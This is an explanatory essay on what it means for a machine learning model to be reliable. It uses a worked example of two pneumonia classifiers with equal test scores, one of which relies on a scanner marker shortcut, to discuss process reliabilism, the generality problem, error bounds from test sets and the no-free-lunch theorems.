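# Reliability in Machine Learning and Its Relation to Explanation

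## What it means to call a machine learning model reliable

Machine learning produces computer programs, called models, whose rules for turning inputs into outputs come from examples instead of from a programmer. Hospitals use them to flag X-rays, and email services use them to catch spam. On the usual view, a model is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs in the cases people use it for. Engineers care about reliability because a model that did well in the laboratory may do badly outside it. Philosophers want to know when a person is justified in believing a model's output, and whether anyone can establish that a model is reliable without understanding how it works. An explanation of a model describes which inputs, features or internal steps produced its output, and people have long disagreed about how much such an explanation adds to the evidence from testing.

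### Models, data and distributions

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey for philosophers by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, presents a simplified version of the standard setting. It starts with a collection of examples, each a pair (X, Y), where X is an input, such as the text of an email, and Y is its correct label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A model is a function f that takes any X and returns a label. Training searches a large family of functions for one that fits the examples well, and the function it finds is the trained model. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent successes, the family is a fixed layout of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers.

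A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different kinds of cases occur in a given setting. One hospital's X-rays have a certain share of children, of smokers, of pictures from the old machine in the basement, and a hospital across town has other shares. Learning theory assumes that the examples are random draws from some distribution P. The accuracy of f is then a probability:

accuracy of f = the probability that f(X) = Y, for a pair (X, Y) drawn at random from P

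Developers almost never know P, so they have to estimate the accuracy of f from examples. They can't safely use the same examples to choose f and to test it, because a function chosen for fitting certain examples will usually do better on those than on new ones. They therefore split the data into a training set, which they use to choose f, and a test set, which they use to estimate its accuracy and should not look at until they have settled on f. This estimate applies to further draws from P, and does not by itself show how accurate f would be on draws from any other distribution.

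### Two classifiers with one score

Suppose a hospital has two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The test set holds 1,000 images, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from healthy people. One of the hospital's scanners prints a small marker in the corner of its images, and staff mostly use that scanner for patients who already look ill. As a result, the marker appears on 450 of the images from patients with pneumonia and 50 of the images from healthy people.

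Classifier M uses only the marker. It outputs "pneumonia" when the marker is there and "healthy" when it isn't. Classifier L uses the lungs, and it is right on 90% of images with or without the marker, for both ill and healthy people.

| Images | Number | M right | L right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | 0 | 45 |
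| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The two classifiers match on each type of error as well as on the total. Each misses 50 ill patients and raises 50 false alarms, so the usual statistics for a yes-or-no test, such as the share of ill patients it catches, are the same for both. Their results differ only when a tester sorts the images by marker, and a tester who has never thought about the marker has no reason to do that.

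M is cruder than any model a hospital would buy, but real models have the same fault. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify disease from annotations on the margins of medical images. Such annotations are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings.

### Opacity

The example is unrealistic in one respect, because the reader knows what M does. A real hospital would have two files of numbers and no description of what M does.

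Most philosophers who discuss this condition start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for scientific computing in general, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, so M is opaque to the radiologist who sees only its answers but transparent to anyone who knows that it reads the marker. Which elements are relevant can also depend on the person. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another skips it as trivial.

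One possible explanation for why large models are opaque comes from Humphreys's work on simulations, which he says are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice. In a 2004 book, quoted in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), he even held that a computation slow enough for a human to examine at every step would become transparent. This seems too optimistic for a neural network, because a very patient person could check every multiplication in M's file and still not notice that together they amount to "there is a marker in the corner". Humphreys's 2009 paper has a better explanation, borrowed from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A complete record of how every molecule in a glass of water moves would be a mountain of computer tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. The engineers at the hospital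 are in much the same position, since they have all the numbers but no description of them in terms of markers and lungs.

### Reliability as a tendency

People who cannot follow a process can still ask how often it gets things right, and a well-known theory of justified belief holds that this is the question that matters. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) compared ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with ways that everyone regards as good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning. The bad ones are often wrong, while the good ones mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view, called process reliabilism, also accounts for degrees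 of justification. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is more justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs based on a good look are also wrong less often.

Much of this also applies to models. Goldman's processes are functions from inputs to outputs, as models are. They are types rather than single events, since only a type can produce true beliefs 80% of the time. (A single process belongs to many types with different success rates, which is the generality problem.) He set no exact threshold because he thought the ordinary notion of justification has none, but he did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. If 90% is good enough, a doctor who believes L about one of the ill patients it misses has a justified false belief. Reasoning isn't at fault when its premises are false, so Goldman required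 only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it reaches enough true conclusions from true premises. The same standard should apply to classifiers. If a clerk attaches the wrong patient's X-ray, L may be wrong about the patient even though it handled the picture correctly.

Goldman confined belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, though with some hesitation, so anyone who applies reliabilism to a model on a hospital server has to extend it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, does so by treating the algorithm itself as reliable or unreliable. On his view, computational reliabilism, a person may believe the output of a reliable algorithm even if nobody can survey its workings.

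The word "tendency" can refer to a frequency or a propensity. On the frequency reading, a process's reliability is the share of right outputs it gives in the cases that actually arise. On the propensity reading, reliability also depends on how the process would do in cases that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the first reading as covering only the actual world and the second as covering other possible worlds too. Durán prefers the propensity reading and sides with the philosopher William Alston, who calls an instrument reliable if it would mostly give good results in a suitable range of cases. Durán contrasts this view with "Goldman's frequentist reliabilism", which is a little unfair to the 1979 paper, because Goldman deliberately left the question open there, taking ordinary usage to be vague about it.

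The choice of reading makes a large difference for M. Suppose the hospital never changes its scanners or habits, and nobody uses M anywhere else. Then M will go on being right about nine times in ten, and on the frequency reading it is exactly as reliable as L. The propensity reading also takes into account what M would do if the manufacturer dropped the marker or a technician switched scanners for a week. If such cases count for much, L is more reliable than M, even if none of them ever happens.

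Goldman noticed another problem with the frequency reading. If only actual frequency matters, a process type with a single instance is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A model that has run once would score 100% or 0%, and a newly trained model would have no score at all. This seems a good reason to prefer the propensity reading for machines, since people want to know whether a model is reliable before they use it. But the propensity reading requires somebody to say which possible cases count. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, mentions situations close to the believer's actual one and situations that are normal for the process in question. Both phrases are loose enough for M's defenders to dispute which cases count, for example by arguing that a picture without the marker is abnormal.

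In everyday life, people rarely have to choose between the readings. According to Goldman, this is because they assume the success rate seen so far will roughly hold in the long run and in other realistic circumstances. That assumption is reasonable for eyesight but often wrong in machine learning. Grote and colleagues open their survey by observing that models with impressive accuracy in training fail in spectacular or unexpected ways after deployment.

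In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call a system ensemble-reliable if it has a disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and use-reliable if it has a disposition to do so in a new one. They base the distinction on drug development, where knowing that a drug works under trial conditions isn't enough to prescribe it to everyone with the disease. M is arguably ensemble-reliable at the hospital where its makers tested it, as long as the scanners stay the same. It is not use-reliable at a clinic whose scanners print no marker, because it classifies every patient there as healthy.

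### Accuracy, consistency, validity and trust

A test score records how a model did on a particular set of images. M and L both scored 900 out of 1,000, and that will stay true however either performs later. The score is evidence about a model's tendency, sometimes very good evidence, but two models with different tendencies can have the same score.

Engineers often use a definition of reliability with more parts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) deals with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, and draws on fields like aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognize when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). It considers more than average performance because a system with an acceptable average can still vary so much from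 run to run that nobody can plan around it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a consistent system as one that reaches the same outcome by a similar path when it runs the same task several times.

By that standard M is perfectly reliable, since it would answer "healthy" every time if it were shown the same unmarked pneumonia patient a thousand times. Consistency is useful, because a model that changes its answer to the same yes-or-no question between runs must be wrong in some of them. But consistency does little to ensure that a model's answers are correct.

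The vocabulary is also confusing, because psychologists who design tests use "reliability" to mean the repeatability of a measurement and contrast it with validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which concerns benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, describes construct validity as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "reliability" in the psychologists' sense when it warns that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target. It also cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using cases that happened to be at hand.

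The X-ray test is of this kind. Its images came from the hospital's own archive, and its score was supposed to measure skill at spotting pneumonia but, in M's case, measures skill at spotting a marker. The fault lies with the test, since a better one would lower M's score without changing M. So validity is a property of a test, or of what people conclude from its scores, while reliability, in the sense used from here on, is a property of the model.

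Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. Ratti and Zuchowski remark that discussions of trust in these systems take reliability for granted as a precondition. A reliable system may therefore still be one that people should not trust with a given job. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of public institutions whose use of opaque models may conflict with democratic values and so raise doubts about whether they exercise their powers legitimately. A tax office could run a very accurate model that it had no legal authority to use, and making the model more accurate would not give the office that authority.

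### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

Suppose two doctors move from the hospital to the clinic without markers. One brings L and the other M, and each has a test report with the same score, 900 out of 1,000. Each examines a healthy patient, gets the answer "healthy" and believes it. Is each doctor justified in believing it?

Internalists hold that justification depends on reasons the believer can find by reflection. Beddor sees a particularly clear version of this view in Descartes, who relied only on grounds he could discover from his armchair. The two doctors have the same reasons, so an internalist will judge them alike. Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Process reliabilism is externalist, since whether a process is reliable usually depends on what the world is like. If reliability is judged by how the classifiers perform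 at this clinic, process reliabilism implies that only the doctor with L has a justified belief, though neither doctor can tell by reflection which of the two she is. Beddor grants that some people find this element of luck disconcerting.

Goldman accepted the consequence. He gives the case of a person who once learned something on excellent evidence and has long since forgotten the evidence. The person can't defend the belief, but Goldman counts it as justified. The best-known case on the other side is one that Laurence BonJour described in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified, despite the reliability of the process behind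 his belief. A doctor who found L on an unlabeled memory stick and followed all its recommendations would be in a similar position, and it is hard not to side with BonJour about her.

One reliabilist reply is that people approve or disapprove of processes based on their track records, and call a belief justified only when it comes from an approved process or one very like it. Clairvoyance is not an approved process, so people don't call the beliefs it produces justified. It's debatable whether this rescues the theory, but it describes quite well what a hospital's purchasing committee does.

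The committee doesn't need to settle much of this dispute, because it faces the same problem on either view. Even if externalists are right and a doctor can be justified in believing L without ever having tested it, the committee still needs evidence to tell which of the two models is reliable. Whether a model is reliable depends on the model and a range of cases, while whether someone has shown it to be reliable depends on their evidence. L was already reliable when its training finished, before anyone had tested it, whereas M comes to the new clinic with a good test report and is useless there.

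*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* holds that developers and the authorities that make decisions with a model must supply the evidence that it is reliable. The people affected by those decisions can't reasonably do this themselves, because it takes statistical, computational and methodological expertise.

Some measures improve both the model and the evidence that it is reliable. Ratti and Zuchowski recommend using data from several hospitals and several types of equipment, because this gives practitioners more reason to believe the system has learned stable patterns instead of the quirks of one source. It should also improve the model, since a marker that only one hospital prints predicts pneumonia poorly across the pooled images. They also recommend documenting where the images came from, which doesn't change the model but helps readers judge whether a new clinic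 resembles those sources.

### Where explanations come in

Explanations mainly provide evidence about a model's reliability. If somebody demonstrates that M's answers depend entirely on the corner of the picture, the hospital learns something important about M, but M's reliability doesn't change. Developers may then blot out the markers and retrain, and the new model may well be better. The improvement would come from the retraining, which the explanation prompted.

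Durán calls the use of such evidence an internalist approach to algorithms, because the justification comes from inside the algorithm, and he calls his own approach externalist. These labels don't quite match the older ones. Descartes and his successors used "internal" to mean accessible to the believer, and the inside of a large neural network is largely inaccessible to a doctor. The test report she carries is external in Durán's sense, but it is the kind of reason an internalist in the older sense would ask her for.

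Explanations of models come in several kinds, and many are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. A feature attribution scores parts of the input by how much each contributed to the output. Durán's example is LIME, which fits a simple model to the behavior of a complicated one around a single case. It might flag "sneeze" and "headache" as counting toward a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" as counting against it. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For one of M's patients, it might be that the answer would have been "healthy" without the marker. An account of internal mechanism identifies what the parts of the network compute and how they combine. Grote and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, a line of research that looks for such accounts by experimenting on networks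 with tools borrowed from neuroscience. Language models can also state their own reasoning in text that sets out steps leading to the answer.

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defines reliability only by whether the model's outputs match those of the phenomenon. It defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model does. A heat map that highlighted the lungs in M's images would reassure a radiologist, but it would misrepresent how M works.

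## Choosing the cases over which reliability is judged

Classifiers M and L each got 900 of the 1,000 test images right, but M's accuracy depends on which images are counted. In 900 of them, the marker and the disease are either both present or both absent. In the other 100, only one of them is present. M is right on every image in the first group and wrong on every image in the second.

| Class of images | Number | M right | L right |
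|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| With the marker | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Without the marker | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Marker and disease go together | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| Marker and disease come apart | 100 | 0% | 90% |

Sorting by marker alone doesn't expose M. A tester has to sort by marker and diagnosis at once.

An ill patient whose image has the marker belongs to both the 1,000 and the 900, so M is either 90% or 100% reliable for her, depending on which class is used. For an ill patient without the marker, the figure is either 90% or 0%. L stays at 90% in every row only because the example includes no feature that affects it. If L did worse on children, its reliability would also depend on the class.

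### The generality problem

Philosophers identified this difficulty in human belief well before anyone raised it about classifiers. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind her belief belongs to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging from the characteristic look of maple leaves that a maple is near, which is much more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable because most solid obstructions are opaque. We can't use process reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until we specify which type counts.

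Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It has to be principled, so a theorist can't pick the type case by case to match the verdict she already wants. They compare doing so to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and deciding what made a horse suitable after the race. The solution also has to give plausible verdicts and remain reliabilist. The last condition rules out types like "belief based on adequate evidence", because the verdict would then depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on reliability. They examine proposals from common sense, psychology and conversational context, and judge the prospects "worse than bleak".

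*Algorithm and Parameters* (Lyons) discusses James Beebe's failed proposal to divide a process by every factor that changes its chance of producing a true belief. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) showed, as Lyons reports, that this makes the types so narrow that a belief is justified if and only if it is true. M's figures of 100% and 0% come from this kind of division, because the images on which marker and disease go together are the images M gets right. The division is also no use to a doctor, who can see the marker but would need the diagnosis she wanted from M to know whether the disease goes with it.

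M is a single file that puts every image through the same steps, so it is clear which process is at work. But Conee and Feldman also ask reliabilists to say which situations count toward a process's success rate, and the file doesn't settle that. Lyons explains how a procedure can have several success rates even though it always gives the same output for the same input. Inputs in dim light differ from inputs in daylight, and a procedure may handle one set well and the other badly. M's inputs vary with the scanners and the habits of the staff.

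Counting every possible input would be principled but useless, because no classifier of this kind would count as reliable. An X-ray image is a grid of numbers, and nearly all possible grids look like static. M and L would still label static "healthy" or "pneumonia", and neither label would be right. Conee and Feldman borrow Alston's more sensible rule, which counts only "situations of the sort we typically encounter". They admit that it isn't clear who "we" are, which matters here because the hospital's staff encounter the marker every day, while the staff of the clinic across town have never seen it.

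### Cases similar to the one at hand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many of a process's uses, from local reliability, which covers only scenarios linked to the one in question. Stefan Buijsman has proposed a local standard with machine learning in mind. As Grote and colleagues summarize it, a process needs to be reliable only in a range of circumstances around the actual case. A measure of similarity fixes the range, which must be large enough that the connection between input and output is not accidental. The proposal is related to the safety condition on knowledge, which says roughly that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

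Limiting the range of cases is attractive because a system can fail on most conceivable inputs and still do very well on the ones people give it. It would be odd to conclude that nobody can get a justified belief from such a system. Buijsman limits the range by the content of the belief and by the similarity of the input.

The limit on content can be worked out from the test set. If M's output is "pneumonia", the cases that count are those where M outputs "pneumonia" and those where it should have. These are the 500 images from ill patients and the 50 from healthy people that set off false alarms. M is right on 450 of these 550 images, or about 82%. L has the same number of false alarms and correct answers, so its figure is also 82%. This figure is useful to a doctor who has just read "pneumonia" on the screen, but it doesn't distinguish the two classifiers.

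So the similarity of the inputs has to separate them. A common kind of distance adds up the differences between two images, feature by feature, with a weight for each:

d(x, x′) = w₁|x₁ − x′₁| + w₂|x₂ − x′₂| + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are features of one image, such as the brightness of a patch or the presence of the marker, and x′₁, x′₂ and so on are the same features of the other. The range is then all images within a chosen distance of the actual one.

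For the ill patient with the marker, M's reliability depends on how much weight the similarity measure gives the marker. If the weight is low, a copy of her image without the marker is a close neighbor of the original. M is right about exactly one image in each such pair, so over a range that contains both versions of every image its reliability is 50%, the same as chance. L does equally well with and without the marker, so its reliability stays at about 90%. If the weight is high, the unmarked copies fall outside the range, nearly all her neighbors are ill patients with markers, and M's reliability rises to about 100%. For the ill patient without a marker, the same high weight gives M a reliability of about 0%. The similarity measure has then produced the same useless division as before.

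Buijsman advises that the range should consist of plausible changes to the input, and that nobody should choose it by looking at where the process succeeds. This helps a good deal. Half the hospital's images have no marker, so an image without one is plausible, and M comes out at 50%, which seems right. But a tester reaches that figure only by treating the marker as something that can change while the lungs stay the same. A tester who judges plausibility from the archive will notice that 450 of the 500 ill patients have the marker, treat ill patients without it as rare, and get 90% again.

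The requirement that success not be accidental doesn't clearly exclude M either. Buijsman appeals to a system's training to explain why its success isn't accidental, but leaves the full account for later. Training could well have produced M's rule because the rule fit this hospital's images, in which case M's success there isn't accidental. Someone could reply that the accident is the staff's habit of sending sicker patients to one scanner. That is a fair reply, but it depends on judging which regularities will last, and anyone who can judge that could have ruled out M without measuring any distances.

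### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons starts from the process instead of the cases. He distinguishes mental processes by their algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that turn inputs into outputs. A person can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by repeated addition, or by the digit-by-digit method taught in school. All three methods give the same answer, but Lyons counts them as different processes because they use different algorithms.

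Algorithms alone are too coarse for Lyons to use in sorting processes into types, since a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one but less reliably. He therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables, such as lighting, attention or mood, that affect processing in a lawlike way across a wide range of inputs. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithm and all the parameter values are the same. The day of the week isn't a parameter, because no psychological law involves it. The truth of the resulting belief isn't one either, because it has no effect on how the mind processes the input, and excluding it lets Lyons avoid the collapse that Dutant and Olsson found.

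Lyons's theory is about minds, so applying it to M stretches it somewhat, but the result is fairly clear. M has one algorithm, which checks the corner and answers accordingly. The patient's disease can't be a parameter, because M's processing is the same whether or not she has it. The marker probably isn't one either. Lyons holds that seeing a dog and seeing a cat differ in "mere content" within one process, and the marker looks like content in that sense. Even if the marker were a parameter, M's reliability would still be 90%, because M is right on 90% of the marked images and 90% of the unmarked ones. Lyons's theory therefore can't give M a reliability of 100% or 0%, which is an advantage over a badly chosen similarity measure.

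But M's 90% is still a figure for this hospital, and L has the same figure. Lyons acknowledges this limit when he asks what to say of a process that yields mostly true beliefs "over here by these rocks" but not a few feet away. He treats this as a separate problem about environments, which his theory isn't meant to solve. That problem matters most for somebody choosing between M and L.

Psychologists discover which algorithms and parameters human minds use, and epistemologists have to accept their findings, which keeps Lyons from choosing types to suit his verdicts. Machine learning has no equally settled science of what goes on inside a large network, but one of his tests carries over rather well. He suggests that recognizing dogs and recognizing cats involve the same algorithm if no one could disable one ability without disabling the other. Researchers may not damage a person's brain to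 test this, but engineers can switch off parts of a network. A model might use the marker when there is one and the lungs when there isn't. If engineers could disable the part that handles markers and leave the other part working, then on Lyons's test the model would contain two algorithms, and its success rate on marked images would be poor evidence of its success rate on unmarked ones. They would have to look inside the model to find this out, whereas they could apply Buijsman's range using only inputs and outputs.

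### Fixing the range by purpose

A hospital has to decide which patients to count when it judges a system's reliability. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, raises the same difficulty for comparisons between doctors and diagnostic systems. People can compare the two over the whole population, the local community, a protected group or the patients with one disease. Doctors may do better in one comparison and the systems in another, and there may be no obvious reason to give one comparison more weight than the rest.

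The intended use of a model can give a reason for choosing some cases over others. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker holds that people should evaluate a scientific model by its adequacy for a purpose, which depends on what the model represents, who is using it, how, and in what circumstances. On this approach, the hospital first states what it will use the model for, and that use determines the cases over which reliability is judged.

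The verdict on M then varies greatly with the hospital's purpose. Suppose the hospital wants only a count of pneumonia cases, to plan beds for next month. M labels 500 images "pneumonia", which is exactly the number of patients who have it, because the 50 misses and the 50 false alarms cancel out. M is a decent tool for this as long as the scanners and the staff's habits stay the same. Suppose instead that the hospital wants to catch pneumonia that the staff haven't noticed. The staff mostly use the scanner that prints the marker for patients who already look ill, so the 50 ill patients without a marker are mostly people nobody was worried about. M misses all 50 and L catches 45. M is worthless for this purpose because its labels only reflect which scanner the staff chose.

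Conee and Feldman would not accept this as a general solution. They consider the idea that the context in which people call a belief justified determines the relevant process, and object that most contexts don't determine one. If someone remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he probably has no type of process in mind, and if he does, he may be wrong about how she formed the belief. But they allow that context can determine the process when a speaker has already listed the options. In their example, a man has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill and shifting into gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. When he jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means.

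A hospital can put itself in that man's position by writing down what a classifier is for and which patients it will see. This doesn't solve the generality problem for Smith and her maple, but a purchasing committee can accept that. The order matters because a seller who chooses the purpose after seeing the results can always offer M as a counting tool, which is the horse-race explanation again. People can also have different purposes for the same output. The planners may be content with M's errors because they cancel out, but that doesn't help the patient it sends home with pneumonia.

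### Language models and the systems around them

The committee can list what M and L are for because each takes a chest X-ray and gives one of two labels. A general-purpose language model, a program that produces text in response to text, has no such list. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about their medicines, so its success rate over all requests would depend heavily on who was using it that month.

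The process is also harder to specify. M is one file, but few people use a language model on its own. They give it instructions, called prompts, connect it to documents it can search, and let it run other programs. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, therefore assesses what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, checkers or reviewers are active for a particular task. In one of his examples, a model writes code, runs it, and revises it after a test fails. A model that has to answer in one go can't do this, even if its first attempt happens to work. The two arrangements may contain the same model and still deserve different verdicts.

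Reynolds has to say where an arrangement stops, because if it included all the surrounding practice, every chatbot would get credit for the resources of human science. He draws the boundary by cause, so information outside the arrangement can't correct the output. He also expects searching documents to help most when the model lacks access to records, and checking answers against each other to help most when they are incoherent. He leaves these predictions for others to test. If they hold, a firm that connects its model to a document store can't assume the model has improved at everything.

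Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, reaches a similar view by examining scientific uses of generative AI, meaning models that produce complex outputs such as images or molecular structures. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, sometimes invents a neat, compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced these errors through training but could not eliminate them. The system also generates many candidate structures, and a separate step ranks them, giving lower scores to those with signs of such errors. Users then get a confidence score for each region of the top-ranked structure. The component that generates structures still makes mistakes, but fewer of them mislead users. Rathkopf concludes that we should evaluate the whole workflow.

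He also holds that past success is a reason to expect further success only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use in relevant ways, and that judging this requires background knowledge of what affects performance. This suggests that someone with that knowledge should set Buijsman's similarity measure. For example, a radiographer who knows why sicker patients end up at one scanner is better placed to set it than an engineer who has only the images.

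The success rate can also depend on the length of the task. Suppose a system completes 80% of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, but only 50% of those that would take a working day. An office that gave it equal numbers of each could expect a success rate of 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%), while one that gave the same system nine short tasks for every long one could expect 77%.

Length is only one way to sort tasks. An office that sorted its work by subject, or by how quickly someone would notice a mistake, would get different groups and probably different success rates.

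## Estimating errors from test data and weighing the serious ones

Once a hospital has decided which patients to consider, it has to estimate how often a classifier is wrong about them. It can't test the classifier on every future patient, so it uses a sample, and the error rate in the sample may differ from the rate among all the patients it's considering.

### What a held-out test justifies

Suppose the hospital draws n images at random from the distribution it cares about, and tests a classifier that its makers finished before anyone drew them. The test score is the share of the n images that the classifier gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this score is likely to be from the true accuracy:

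probability that score and accuracy differ by more than ε ≤ 2exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is any margin the hospital cares to choose, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. For 1,000 images and a margin of 5 points (ε = 0.05), the right-hand side is 2exp(−5), or about 1.3%. People usually work the other way round, fixing the probability at 5% and solving for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

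With 1,000 images the margin is 4.3 points, so L's test supports an accuracy of 90% plus or minus 4.3 points at 95% confidence. With 10,000 images the margin would be 1.4 points. The margin is wide because the inequality holds for every distribution and every level of accuracy. The usual normal approximation would give about 1.9 points for a score of 900 out of 1,000.

The 95% guarantee describes the procedure rather than any particular result, and as Grote and colleagues point out, it holds only before sampling. If many hospitals each drew 1,000 images, no more than about one in twenty should get a score that is off by more than 4.3 points. A hospital that has drawn an unrepresentative set of images can't tell that from its score.

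The formula uses only the number of images and the margin, not how the classifier works, so M gets the same 90% plus or minus 4.3 points as L. This is correct for M as long as the images come from the same hospital. A tester who compared the two classifiers image by image would find that they disagree on 180 of the 1,000, which shows that they follow different rules. But each is right on 90 of those 180, so the comparison doesn't show which one to buy.

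The margin also grows if the hospital tests several classifiers and keeps the best. Someone who watches twenty people toss coins and picks the one with the most heads will overrate his skill at tossing heads, and the winner of a test may likewise have been lucky. To keep the total chance of a misleading score at 5%, testers can allow each of 20 classifiers a twentieth of that chance:

ε = √(ln(2 × 20 / 0.05) / 2n)

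On 1,000 images the margin is now 5.8 points. It grows slowly with the number of classifiers and would be only 7.3 points for 1,000 of them, provided their makers had finished them all before anyone saw a score.

### Overfitting and capacity

Training also chooses the best performer, but from a far larger set of candidates, some of which will fit the training data in ways that don't carry over to new cases. In the extreme case, a function could store every training image with its label and guess on all others. It would be right on every training image and about half of new ones. Choosing a function that fits the training data much better than it fits new cases is called overfitting.

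Statistical learning theory deals with this risk by measuring the capacity of the family of functions that training searches. Grote and colleagues explain capacity as how much a small change in the data can change the best-fitting function. Moving one point on a graph barely tilts the best-fitting straight line, but it can greatly change the shape of the best-fitting polynomial of degree five. The theory's main guarantees are that if the sample is large enough for the family's capacity, the best-fitting function's success rate on the training data is probably close to its accuracy on new cases. Developers who meet this condition can use the same data to choose a function and estimate its accuracy.

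Deep networks, meaning large neural networks, are far outside these limits. The simplest measure of capacity is the number of functions in the family, which replaces the 20 in the last formula. A network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can compute up to 2 to the power of 32 million functions. Its developers would need about 4.4 billion training images to get a margin of 5 points by this method. With 1,000 images, the margin would be over 10,000 points, which is useless because an estimate of accuracy can't be off by more than 100 points.

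There are better measures than counting, but they haven't solved the problem. Grote and colleagues note that developers increasingly search families of unbounded capacity, for which the theory can give no interesting guarantee. A deep network trained on random noise will fit the noise very well and then fail on new cases, as the theory predicts. But there is no widely accepted explanation for why networks trained on real data so often succeed.

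The test set therefore has to supply nearly all the statistical evidence about a deep network. The network's capacity doesn't affect the margin of error, because the function was fixed before the test. With 1,000 test images, the margin is 4.3 percentage points whether the classifier has one rule or a billion adjustable numbers. The drawback is that developers can't train on the images they keep for testing.

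### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

All of these margins depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the sample. Hume asked what could justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic can't, because they could differ without contradiction, and neither can experience, because any argument from past experience already assumes the resemblance. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni treated the problem of induction as a question about which methods of inference are reliable, and they took statistical learning theory to answer part of it. That answer assumes a common distribution, which is much of what Hume doubted.

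The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make things worse. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the earlier bowls. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 methods of prediction, because a method has to give an answer for each of the seven records the person might have on waking. Every method is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, including those that predict the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

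David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation chooses the candidate that does best on parts of the data held back from training. In Wolpert's view, there is no formal reason to prefer this to choosing the candidate that does worst. A hospital that bought the classifier with the higher test score would have no better formal justification than one that bought the lower-scoring classifier.

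Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging because giving the eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that each bowl is a fresh coin toss, and nobody can learn to predict coin tosses. Wolpert held that anyone who prefers different weights has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the equal weights are Wolpert's own assumption, which he has to justify and hasn't. Their reply seems right. A weaker result still holds without the averaging. For every method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, meaning that it suits some situations and not others.

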